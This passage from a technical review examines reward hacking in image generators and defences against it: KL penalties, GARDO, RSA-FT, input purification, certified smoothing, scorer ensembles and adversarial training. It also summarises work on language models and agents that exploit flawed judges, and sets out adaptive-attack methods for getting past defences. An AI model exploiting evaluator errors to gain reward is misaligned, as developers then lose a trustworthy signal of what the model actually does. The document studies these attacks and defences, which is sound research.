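*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses a related idea to make images from CLIP's gradient without a generator. It builds the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size, and the optimiser adjusts all the layers at once. A pixel in a coarse layer covers many pixels of the final image, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. For the single-pixel layer, this means adding 50,176 gradients. If they are all equal, the sum is 50,176 times as large as one of them, but if their signs are random, it is typically only about 224 times as large. The coarse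 layers therefore amplify gradients that are consistent across a region, while fine fluctuations mostly cancel.

Together with random shifts, added noise and the use of several CLIP models at once, this produced recognisable pictures whose power falls with frequency much as it does in photographs. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, and their high-scoring images still looked like noise. The way the search represents an image can therefore determine whether optimising against the same kind of network produces a recognisable picture or noise. A recognisable picture may still score higher than it deserves.

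### Penalising drift during training

In reinforcement learning, the usual limit is a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from making images that the original generator would rarely have made:

maximise: average score − β · KL(trained generator, original generator)

The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an image ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose two images were equally likely before optimisation and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.04, the higher-scoring image becomes 12 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.01 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. The formula doesn't account for whether a score is deserved, so an overrated image gains as much as a good one with the same score. The penalty only limits the size of that gain.

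It also slows down useful learning. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, propose penalising only suspicious images. For each image in a batch, they calculate

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the reward − average share it beats on two other scorers

The other scorers are ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two has a suspicion of 0.55. The KL penalty applies to roughly the tenth of the images with the highest suspicion. GARDO also favours good images that differ from the rest of their group, so that the generator doesn't keep making the same picture.

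He et al. trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image has the right objects in the right number, colour and position. "Variety" measures how much images differ for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
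| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, HPSv3 fell by nearly three points. The ordinary KL penalty prevented the fall but reduced the GenEval gain by more than a third. GARDO kept the whole gain and most of the quality, though its HPSv3 and PickScore were slightly below those of the untrained generator. This result is the best evidence that a limit can do more than hold the score down. An image with the right objects can be good or bad, so the generator could avoid bad images and keep the reward high.

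It is less clear how well GARDO would work when the reward is a preference scorer. In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. Ordinary training tended to add unnecessary detail to the images, and GARDO did better on the scorers used to check the results. But two of those scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, are also used to select which images GARDO penalises. The aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, so GARDO might not penalise an image that exploits a weakness they share. He and colleagues did not have people judge the results.

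GARDO also weakens the limit by replacing the fixed original generator, which holds back progress late in training, with a copy of the current one at least every 100 steps. The penalty then restricts only recent changes, so many small steps can add up to a large one. If one scorer has an error that the other two miss, training could still reach it, but more slowly.

### Should anything be searching for high scores?

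Researchers who worry about more capable AI systems disagree about whether limits like these are the right approach. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, argued that many plans for making AI safe involve training one system on the judgements of another, which rewards the first for finding the second's mistakes. They doubt that greater ability will remove those mistakes, because a program that played Go far better than any human still lost to simple adversarial strategies. In their view, developers could either make the judging systems robust or find training methods that still work when the judge is easy to fool.

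The image experiments suggest that limiting the optimiser prevents the exploitation as long as a modest improvement is enough. A developer who wants the last few points of PickScore has to search harder, and the damage appeared under that harder search.

In *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (2022), Alex Turner objects to building an agent that searches for the plan a grader rates highest. Some plan will almost certainly fool the grader, and such an agent has every reason to look for it. Penalties and better graders only make that plan harder to find. Turner compares two children, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to think he works hard. Only the second gains anything from deceiving her. Turner would therefore aim for agents that care about the work, rather than try to build a grader that can withstand an agent trying to fool it.

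Turner's view is hard to apply to image generators, which don't make plans or want anything. The training algorithm or the noise optimiser searches for high scores, whatever the generator is like inside. The view also requires a way to produce agents with the right motives, and training them on a flawed grader could still reward the wrong motives.

Methods such as Diffusion-DPO train a generator directly on a fixed set of human choices, without a separate scorer to maximise. The generator can still pick up a faint texture that happens to be more common in the preferred images. But training generates no new images for a scorer to overrate, so it has no way to find errors that weren't in the original choices.

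## Can a finished scorer be made harder to fool?

Developers can make a finished scorer somewhat harder to fool without changing its weights. They can train the generator on the lowest score found near each image, clean the image before scoring it, average the scores of noisy copies, or combine several scorers. These defences usually get weaker when the search for high-scoring images can take them into account, as a generator trained on the defended score always can.

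### Training on the worst nearby score

Kim and Sim, who measured how sharp HPSv2 is around generated images, turned that measure into a defence called Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT). Sharpness is how far the score can drop within a distance ρ of an image. RSA-FT trains the generator on the score after that drop:

flattened score = lowest r(x + δ), over all changes δ of length ρ or less

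A small disturbance to the image should remove a high score that depends on a delicate pattern of pixels, but not one that comes from good composition.

As in their sharpness measurements, Kim and Sim estimate the minimum with one step against the reward gradient g:

δ = −ρ · g / |g|

Here |g| is the length of the gradient. Over a short enough step, the score falls by the length of the step times the slope, which gives

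flattened score ≈ r(x) − ρ · |g|

To first order, the method subtracts the perturbation radius ρ times the gradient norm from the score. If two images both score 25 but have gradient norms of 100 and 10, a ρ of 0.01 gives them flattened scores of 24 and 24.9, so training favours the second.

RSA-FT's penalty can help only where the score is steeper around some high-scoring images than around others. If the scorer were linear, its gradient would be the same for every image, so the penalty would subtract the same amount from every score. Training would then go in the same direction as without the penalty, even if the scorer gave far too much weight to fine texture.

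RSA-FT makes a matching change to the generator's weights. If h is the gradient of the score with respect to those weights, the shift is

ε = −ρ_w · h / |h|

and it costs about ρ_w · |h| points. For each update, the method generates an image with the slightly worse weights, shifts that image too, and calculates how to raise the score from there. It then applies the update to the original weights. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to perform well even when its weights change a little. Kim and Sim treat the weight shift as fixed while calculating the update, which avoids second derivatives.

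### What RSA-FT achieved

The correlations that motivated the method (−0.802 between HPSv2's sharpness and PickScore, −0.669 for ImageReward) are only weak evidence that sharpness causes the damage, and the training results are a better test of that.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with four gradient methods, each with and without RSA-FT. DRaFT-LV is a version of DRaFT, and DRTune saves computation by tracing the gradient through only a tenth of the denoising steps. The table gives average scores on the HPD prompts, which come from HPSv2's own benchmark.

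| Training method | HPSv2.1, ordinary | HPSv2.1, RSA-FT | PickScore, ordinary | PickScore, RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp improved most, and its ImageReward score also rose, from 0.032 to 0.528. But ordinary AlignProp was a poor starting point, since it raised the training reward by less than 1.4 points while ReFL raised it by more than 11. A defence that only blocked exploitation would tend to lower the training reward, but here it rose by seven points, so much of the gain probably came from steadier optimisation. AlignProp traces the gradient back through a random number of denoising steps, and long chains can make gradients explode.

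Shifting only the image brought AlignProp to 30.98 on HPSv2.1, and shifting only the weights brought it to 31.56. The weight shift helped slightly more even though it doesn't directly disturb the scorer's input, which makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to removing adversarial patterns.

Another doubt concerns the size of the image shift, ρ, which Kim and Sim set to 0.01. If that is the total length of the change to a 512-pixel colour image, with brightness running from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 0.003/255. A change of 4/255 is more than a thousand times larger. The code may scale the shift differently, but as written the method offers no obvious protection against changes of the size used in most attacks.

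RSA-FT doesn't seem to work simply by keeping the generator close to its original state. With ReFL, it reduced the statistical distance (FID) between the trained and original generators' images from 76.4 to 48.7, but with DRTune the distance rose slightly, from 88.8 to 92.9.

Most of these comparisons use other scorers in place of human judges. Kim and Sim also asked 17 annotators to compare images from two larger generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, trained with ReFL and DRTune. The annotators preferred the RSA-FT images in 57% to 65% of comparisons for appearance, and in 57% to 68% for matching the prompt. Kim and Sim say the study is too small to be conclusive. It also left out AlignProp, which had the largest improvement in the table, so nobody has checked whether people would see that improvement.

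### Cleaning the image before scoring it

A simpler defence is to blur, compress or otherwise process the image to try to destroy the pattern that raises its score. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, tested 17 such methods on seven no-reference quality metrics, against 14 attacks meant to raise the score. They used 1,000 photographs with human ratings for most of the tests and smaller sets for the slower attacks.

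First they attacked each metric without the cleaning step, then cleaned the resulting images. Next, for every cleaning method that gradients can pass through, they attacked the cleaning step and the metric together. The table gives the correlation between the metrics' rankings and human rankings, averaged over metrics and attacks.

| Cleaning method | Unattacked images | Attack ignores cleaning | Attack includes cleaning |
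|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | – |
| Mirror image | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.356 |
| JPEG compression | 0.735 | 0.718 | not tested |
| Differentiable version of JPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| Added random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.567 |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 0.598 | 0.241 |
| MPRNet, a denoising network | 0.646 | 0.562 | 0.517 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 0.278 |
| DiffPure, a diffusion model | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.466 |

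When the attack was not designed to get past the image-cleaning step, JPEG compression restored nearly all of the scorer's lost agreement with human judgments and only slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary images. DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, reduced accuracy far more and took 2.6 seconds per image.

Blurring the images worked worse than using no defence. Gushchin and colleagues call it counterintuitive that filtering out high frequencies doesn't help. This is probably partly because a quality metric is meant to detect blur, so blurring every picture hides what the metric measures. A preference scorer that depends more on composition might lose less accuracy, but the benchmark includes none.

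Flipping a picture works well against a pattern designed for the unflipped version, but an attacker who knows about the flip only has to mirror the pattern, which is why the last column matters. Flipping therefore provides no real protection, and its 0.356 is a reasonable estimate of what these attacks would do to an undefended metric. The differentiable JPEG's 0.651 is a substantial improvement on that. With JPEG, scores still moved by an average of 32% of the metric's range when the attack accounted for the compression, compared with 12% when it didn't.

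### Why the attack has to know about the defence

An attack designed with full knowledge of a defence is called an adaptive attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for classifiers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, but the classifiers behind them were still easy to fool. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

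Some of these defences include a step that has no useful gradient. JPEG, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves the rounded value the same. Athalye and colleagues ran the real compression when calculating the output, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when calculating the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough for an attack. The benchmark's "not tested" entry for ordinary JPEG is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

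Other defences change the image at random each time, so an attack that follows the gradient for one random version may fail on the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random versions at every step. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers had considered an attack on all the possible versions computationally impossible. Averaging reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

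Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defence that cleaned images by cropping, rescaling, JPEG compression and two more elaborate methods. Its best versions had kept more than 60% accuracy under earlier attacks. The new attacks reduced that to 0%, even at the smallest limit on image changes that the developers had considered.

That is a much worse result for JPEG than the 0.651 in the quality benchmark. The tasks differ, and Gushchin and colleagues averaged over 14 attacks, some of them weak, while an optimiser needs only one that works. They also found that random methods such as cropping and rotation held up relatively well, and attributed this to randomness being harder for attacks to adapt to. If their attacks used the gradient from only one random version at a time, averaging gradients over many versions might remove much of that advantage.

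*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence as a sanity check at most. It also considers it a red flag when an adaptive attack does no better than an unaware one, because this suggests that the adaptive attack was badly designed.

For image generators, the adaptive result is usually the relevant one, even though nobody is deliberately attacking the scorer. If a developer applies JPEG compression before scoring and trains on the resulting score, the gradient reflects both the compression and the scorer. Reinforcement learning doesn't use the scorer's gradient, but it also rewards only patterns that survive the compression. The unaware result applies when a developer optimises for the plain scorer and later cleans the images as a check.

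By this standard, RSA-FT has been partly tested. The generator trained on the flattened score itself, but Kim and Sim don't report an attack designed to raise that score as far as possible within a fixed budget.

### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing avoids the contest between attacks and defences by proving a limit on what any attack can do. In its original form, it adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the resulting guarantee. If one label is sufficiently more common than the rest, no change shorter than a certain length can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. That length is the certified radius:

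certified radius = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The same method could certify a preference by using "A beats B" and "B beats A" as the two labels.

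Quality metrics return a number instead of a label, so Gushchin and colleagues divided each metric's range into ten equal segments and added a class at either end for scores outside it. The average certified radius was between 0.18 and 0.20 for the four methods they tested this way. If an image changes by less than its certified radius, its score is guaranteed to stay in the same segment, though it can still move by up to a tenth of the range.

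These radii are very small. The photographs contain 589,824 brightness values, so if brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 1/255 produces a change of length about 3. A budget of 4/255 per value allows a change of length 12, some 60 times the certified radius. An attack of that size may fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

A certificate also guarantees only that the score is stable. If the scorer gives high scores to oversaturated images, smoothing can certify that those scores will stay high.

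### Smoothing the features instead of the pixels

Adding noise to an image changes the quality that the model is meant to rate. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) instead adds noise after most of the network has processed the image. It keeps this main part of the network fixed and trains a small module that reduces the main part's output to 512 features between 0 and 1, along with a new final part that turns those features into a score. This modifies the scorer but takes much less training than building a new one.

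For each image, FS-IQA adds noise of strength σ_f to the features 2,000 times, scores every version and returns the median. A theorem then limits how far that median can move. If the features change by no more than a distance d, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

Φ(−d / σ_f) and Φ(d / σ_f)

With d equal to σ_f, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the noisy scores are close together, the guarantee is tight.

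To say anything about the image, FS-IQA needs to know how far a change in the pixels can move the features. It calculates the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change around that image, and sets

certified image radius = σ_f / largest stretch

For example, if σ_f is 0.1 and the largest stretch is 2, the radius is 0.05. Each image gets its own radius, and FS-IQA did not certify 1.5% of the images.

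This last step weakens the guarantee because it assumes that the network behaves linearly all the way to the edge of the radius, when the stretch may be greater a short distance away. For example, if moving the image by u changes a feature by u + 50u², the stretch at the starting point is 1, so with σ_f at 0.1 the formula gives a radius of 0.1. Moving that far changes the feature by 0.6, six times the allowed amount. Shumitskaya and colleagues also checked their limits experimentally, but that doesn't prove them. The radius in the image is therefore an approximation, although the guarantee for the features is sound up to sampling error.

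Their main result is that FS-IQA stays accurate. The table gives the correlation with human rankings, averaged over three no-reference metrics.

| Where the noise goes | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the image | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Into the image, followed by a trained denoiser | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Into the features (FS-IQA) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

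But a strength of 0.5 in the features isn't the same as 0.5 in the pixels, so the figures in a column don't reflect equal amounts of protection. A fairer comparison would measure each method's accuracy at the same certified image radius. FS-IQA is faster when it returns only the score, taking 33 milliseconds per image, while the methods with a denoiser take more than seven seconds. Calculating the certificate raises FS-IQA's time to 6.9 seconds.

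Shumitskaya and colleagues also attacked 100 images with changes far beyond the certified radius, using ten steps of I-FGSM. The undefended metric's scores rose by as much as 60%, while FS-IQA's fell. They regard the fall as robustness, since the attack had visibly damaged the images. But an attack aimed at FS-IQA should be able to raise its score at least a little, and Athalye and colleagues list an attack's failure to improve with a larger budget as a warning sign of a poor test. The attack seems to have targeted the undefended metric, so FS-IQA still needs to be tested with an attack designed against it.

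### Averaging over shifted copies

Developers can also average the score over altered copies of an image without seeking a certificate. Small shifts work especially well against fine patterns. If a checkerboard of single pixels moves one pixel to the side, its light and dark squares swap places. A linear scorer that adds 2 points for the original pattern subtracts 2 for the shifted one, so the average is zero. A patch of sky looks almost the same after the shift, so its score barely changes. Adding random noise instead of shifting the copies would not help here, because it leaves a linear scorer's average unchanged.

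*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) optimised images to match a text for 1,000 steps, at each step averaging CLIP's scores for 32 copies with random shifts, colour changes and missing patches. This produced recognisable pictures even with ordinary CLIP. Versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks gave better pictures, with much less high-frequency noise, so averaging did not remove the whole weakness.

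Averaging over 32 copies requires 32 evaluations of the scorer at each step. In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) accept that averaging works when optimising a single image, but consider it too computationally demanding for training a generator. They prefer several different scorers.

### Several scorers at once

An ensemble combines the scores of several models, usually by averaging them. Luo and colleagues assume that good images score highly on every model, while each model's undeserved high scores are random and not shared with the others. Their sample images partly support this. Training on HPSv2.1 alone gave oversaturated colours even with other safeguards, and the images improved as they added scorers. They also had to scale each scorer's gradient to the same length, because the CLIP score stayed low with a simple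 weighted sum.

Whether scorers share their errors is therefore the crux. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for any set of automatic judges. Suppose that J judges have errors of equal variance s², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is c. The variance of the average error is

s² · [ 1/J + c · (J − 1)/J ]

If c is 0, five judges reduce the variance to a fifth of its original value. If c is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6 of that value, about the same as 1.7 independent judges would. At that c, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance only as much as two independent ones.

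Search then picks out the errors that remain. If v is the variance of the average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best of K images is on average overrated by at most

√(2 · v · ln K)

apart from any error that is the same for every image. The table applies this limit to the best of 1,000 images, in standard deviations of a single judge's error.

| Correlation between errors | 1 judge | 5 judges | 100 judges |
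|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Adding judges with highly correlated errors hardly helps. The limit also applies to a search that uses earlier scores to choose each candidate, but only if the errors stay within the same bounds at every step. Following a gradient can break that condition by leading to images where the errors are larger and more correlated than on ordinary images.

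Image scorers share some errors, such as the bias towards attractive faces. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the images were still oversaturated. Adding other scorers would not have done much about distorted objects either. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, the prompt-matching judge ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, and UnifiedReward did so in 92.

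The evidence on ensembles is clearer for language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member. For images, this suggests that adding ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, to a CLIP-based scorer should help more than adding another CLIP-based scorer.

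*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, with other language models judging its solutions. The problems had known answers, so the judges' scores could be compared with actual correctness. Using several judges made training smoother, but it still collapsed as it had with one judge, with the scores rising while the share of correct answers fell.

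Training on an ensemble also resembles a transfer attack. SEGA averaged the gradients of three accessible quality metrics, and the resulting attack fooled other metrics whose internals were hidden. A generator trained on the average of several scorers also follows an averaged gradient. Errors peculiar to one scorer tend to cancel, and the search concentrates on errors that fool all of them.

As with a single second scorer, disagreement within the ensemble can't expose these shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal them, so developers need an outside measure, such as human ratings, or further assumptions about the errors. An outside measure has errors too, and with only one, developers can't tell its noise from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures of different kinds, whose errors are unrelated.

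## Can a scorer be trained to resist?

Training can make a scorer much harder to fool, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, but the best evidence comes from quality metrics. Nobody appears to have published a version of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3 with adversarial training, a gradient penalty or a redesigned network. For preference scorers, developers have instead tried building larger scorers and updating the scorer while the generator trains.

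### The right score for an altered image

Adversarial training, which makes classifiers partly resistant to attack, is a min–max problem. For a scorer it reads

minimise over the scorer's weights: average over images x of [ largest error on x + δ, over all changes δ within the budget ]

For each batch of images, an attack searches for the changes that make the scorer's error largest, usually by following the gradient for several steps. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. The updated weights have new weak points, so the attack has to run again for every batch.

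Calculating the training error on an altered image requires a correct answer for that image. A classifier can keep the original label, but faint speckle might lower a photograph's quality from 7.0 to 6.6, and nobody has rated the altered version. Using 7.0 as the target trains the metric not to lower its score for real damage.

Some researchers lower the rating by the amount of damage that another metric detects. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, see two difficulties with this: the correction has to be matched to each dataset's rating scale, and an attack may fool the other metric as well.

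Preference scorers might have less trouble, because they are trained on choices instead of ratings. If people clearly prefer image A to image B, a change of a few brightness steps shouldn't reverse the choice. Suppose a scorer gives A 1.5 and B 0.5, and an attack lowers A's score and raises B's by half a point each. This ties the scores and raises the Bradley–Terry loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training on the altered pair would push the scores apart again. The assumption is weaker for close pairs, where a slightly visible flaw could change which image people prefer.

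### Ranking against untouched images

BiRQA is a full-reference metric, which rates a damaged image by comparing it with the undamaged original. Gushchin and colleagues train it to keep each attacked image's score within a range, rather than at an exact target. In each batch of 16 images, an attack alters eight to raise their scores, and the other eight serve as unaltered anchors. For each altered image, they find the two anchors whose human ratings lie just above and just below the image's own rating before the attack. The model is penalised only if the altered image's score falls outside the range between those two anchors.

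Suppose an image has a rating of 6.0, and the metric gives its neighbouring anchors scores of 5.9 and 6.2. If the attack raises the image's score to 7.0, the violation is 0.8. Half of the training loss comes from the four worst violations in the batch, and the other half is the metric's ordinary loss.

Gushchin and colleagues prove a bound on the error:

largest error ≤ ε + η + v

Here ε is the largest error on any anchor, η is the largest gap between an altered image's rating and those of its neighbouring anchors, and v is the worst violation. An altered image scores at most v above its upper anchor, that anchor scores at most ε above its own rating, and the anchor's rating is at most η above the image's. The image's score is therefore at most ε + η + v above its rating, and the same argument with the lower anchor limits how far the score can fall below it. With ratings from 0 to 10, an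 ε of 0.1, an η of 0.25 and a v of 0.1 limit the error to 0.45.

The bound applies only to the altered images produced in training, because v is known only for those. A stronger attack on a new image could cause a much larger violation. Gushchin and colleagues therefore also tested the finished metric against four attacks not used in training, each with a budget of 8/255. The table gives BiRQA's correlation with human rankings on KADID-10k, a standard set of damaged photographs. C&W and AutoAttack are strong gradient attacks developed for classifiers, and FACPA was designed for quality metrics.

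| Training | No attack | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.503 |
| Adversarial, ratings unchanged | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.502 |
| Adversarial, ratings adjusted for damage | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.788 |
| Adversarial, with anchors | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.813 |

Anchored training lowered the correlation on unattacked images by only 0.013, and by 0.005 to 0.009 on three other datasets. It roughly doubled the correlation under the two strongest attacks, but the resulting 0.6 is still far below 0.94. Training took about two and a half times as long as usual. Two other full-reference metrics, LPIPS and TOPIQ, also did best under attack with anchored training.

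Anchored training hardly relaxes the assumption that ratings stay unchanged. Each batch covers a twentieth of the rating scale and contains eight anchors, so neighbouring anchors are only about 1/140 of the scale apart. On a scale of 0 to 10, this allows a drop in quality of at most 0.07. Training with unchanged ratings was nearly useless, but the advantage of anchored training may come mostly from comparing images with one another, keeping half the batch clean, or concentrating on the worst violations, rather than from a different assumed score.

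BiRQA can't score a generator's pictures, because a newly generated picture has no undamaged original to compare it with. Its training method could still carry over to preference scorers, with unaltered generated images as the anchors.

### Penalising steep scores

Another defence avoids the question of the right score by asking only that the score change little. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, start from the reasoning behind FGSM. If each input can change by at most ε, then for small changes

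largest change in score ≈ ε · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient)

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the sum can be large even when each term is tiny. Training can reduce it, but penalising it directly means differentiating the gradient itself, which is slow for large networks. Liu, Yang and colleagues approximate it by taking a small step of size h in the direction of the gradient's signs, written sign(g) here:

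loss = ordinary loss + λ · ( [score of x + h·sign(g) − score of x] / h )²

The altered image in this formula is the one FGSM would produce with a budget of h. In effect, this is one-step adversarial training in which the target score for the altered image is the metric's score for the original. It needs no new human ratings, but it also trains the metric not to penalise any real damage caused by a change of that size.

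Liu, Yang and colleagues tried the penalty on four no-reference metrics and found that attacks changed their scores less. The penalty also lowered the metrics' correlation with human rankings on unattacked images. HyperIQA's correlation fell from 0.899 to 0.859, while the other three metrics lost between 0.005 and 0.012.

The penalty also limits the slope only near each training image, so the score may still climb steeply a little further away. RSA-FT, the defence that trains a generator on the worst nearby score, penalises the slope too, but it moves the generator towards flatter regions and does not change the scorer.

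A preference scorer could reduce its gradients by shrinking all its scores towards one another, which would make it look more robust without changing how easily an attack reorders images. A quality metric has less room to do this because its scores have to match human ratings. A fair test on PickScore would therefore compare the size of the gradient with the usual spread of scores between images.

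### Redesigning the network

Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, change the network's structure so that it magnifies small changes less. An ordinary layer can stretch the difference between an image and its altered version, and many layers in a row can turn a tiny difference into a large one. An orthogonal layer can't do this, because it preserves lengths. If H is the layer and δ the change in its input, then

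length of (H(x + δ) − Hx) = length of δ

Making every layer orthogonal would limit the whole network's sensitivity, but it would slow the network down and use more memory. Meleshin and colleagues insert a single block instead. The block pools its input into a square grid, reduces the number of channels, and applies a Fourier transform followed by an orthogonal convolution. They also remove redundant channels from the network and fine-tune it to recover accuracy.

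This design was compared with the other two defences on Linearity, a no-reference metric. The table gives running times relative to the undefended version.

| Defence | Correlation with human rankings, no attack | Average rise in score under attack | Training time | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial training with adjusted ratings | 0.855 | −0.209 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
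| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.904 | 0.265 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal block near the start | 0.766 | 0.415 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Orthogonal block late in the network | 0.923 | 0.289 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

When placed late in the network, the block barely reduced accuracy and lowered the average rise in score by about 30%. But it made scoring nearly three times as slow, which matters when a generator needs scores for millions of images. When placed near the start, the block badly reduced accuracy and gave no protection by this measure. The pooling there probably discards detail that the later layers need.

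One orthogonal block doesn't guarantee robustness, because the layers before and after it can still amplify a change. The pooling and the removal of channels may also account for some of the improvement.

Adversarial training resisted the attack best in this comparison, but it reduced accuracy more than the late block or the gradient penalty did. Its figure is negative because the attack, which was meant to raise scores, lowered them on average. As with FS-IQA, the scores may have fallen because the attack actually damaged the images or because it was poorly aimed. Meleshin and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects only against attacks like those used in training. BiRQA's results are some evidence against that, since anchored training helped against four attacks it hadn't included.

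### Starting from a robust CLIP

PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor all use CLIP, so another option is to make CLIP robust first. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* describes versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images without labels, so nobody has to decide what score an altered image should get. A common method is to train the network to represent an altered image as the original CLIP represented the unaltered one.

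The study used these robust CLIP models to measure how similar two images look to people. Without any training on that task, they did better than existing metrics. After fine-tuning for it, they matched the best existing metrics and remained robust. The study also tested how well the metrics helped detect sexual or otherwise unsafe images. A small perturbation completely defeated detection based on ordinary metrics, while the robust metric stayed accurate under attack and performed about as well as the others on unaltered images. Unlike most of the defences tested on quality metrics, robust CLIP showed no clear loss of accuracy in these comparisons.

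Image similarity differs from preference, and the study didn't train a preference scorer. The LAION predictor would be the easiest to convert, because only the small network on top of CLIP would need retraining. PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tune CLIP itself, and they might need adversarial training at that stage too, because ordinary preference training could undo some of the robustness.

### Updating the scorer as the generator learns

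A fixed scorer has the same errors throughout the generator's training, so each round of optimisation can exploit them further. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) correct the scorer during training. They use Flow-GRPO to train the generator Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward, and compare its images with reference images that another generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same prompts. Whenever the generator's images score higher on average than the references, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and train the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher and the generator's images lower.

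The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with ordinary Flow-GRPO and to 22.78 with Adv-GRPO. A KL penalty, which limits drift from the original generator, held it to 21.84. In a test with 100 prompts and three raters for each, human raters preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons. The Adv-GRPO result is stronger evidence of a real defence than most limits on the optimiser have produced, because the images improved at nearly the same score.

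The comparison slightly favours Adv-GRPO because ordinary Flow-GRPO had no access to Qwen-Image's pictures. The updates also didn't remove PickScore's biases. Raters preferred the aesthetics of the Adv-GRPO images to those of the untrained generator's images 72.6% of the time, but image quality declined.

Mao and colleagues therefore tried a version without a preference scorer. It uses DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and keeps its weights fixed. A small classifier on top learns to tell the reference pictures from the generator's, using both the whole image and randomly chosen patches. Such a classifier is called a discriminator, and its output becomes the reward.

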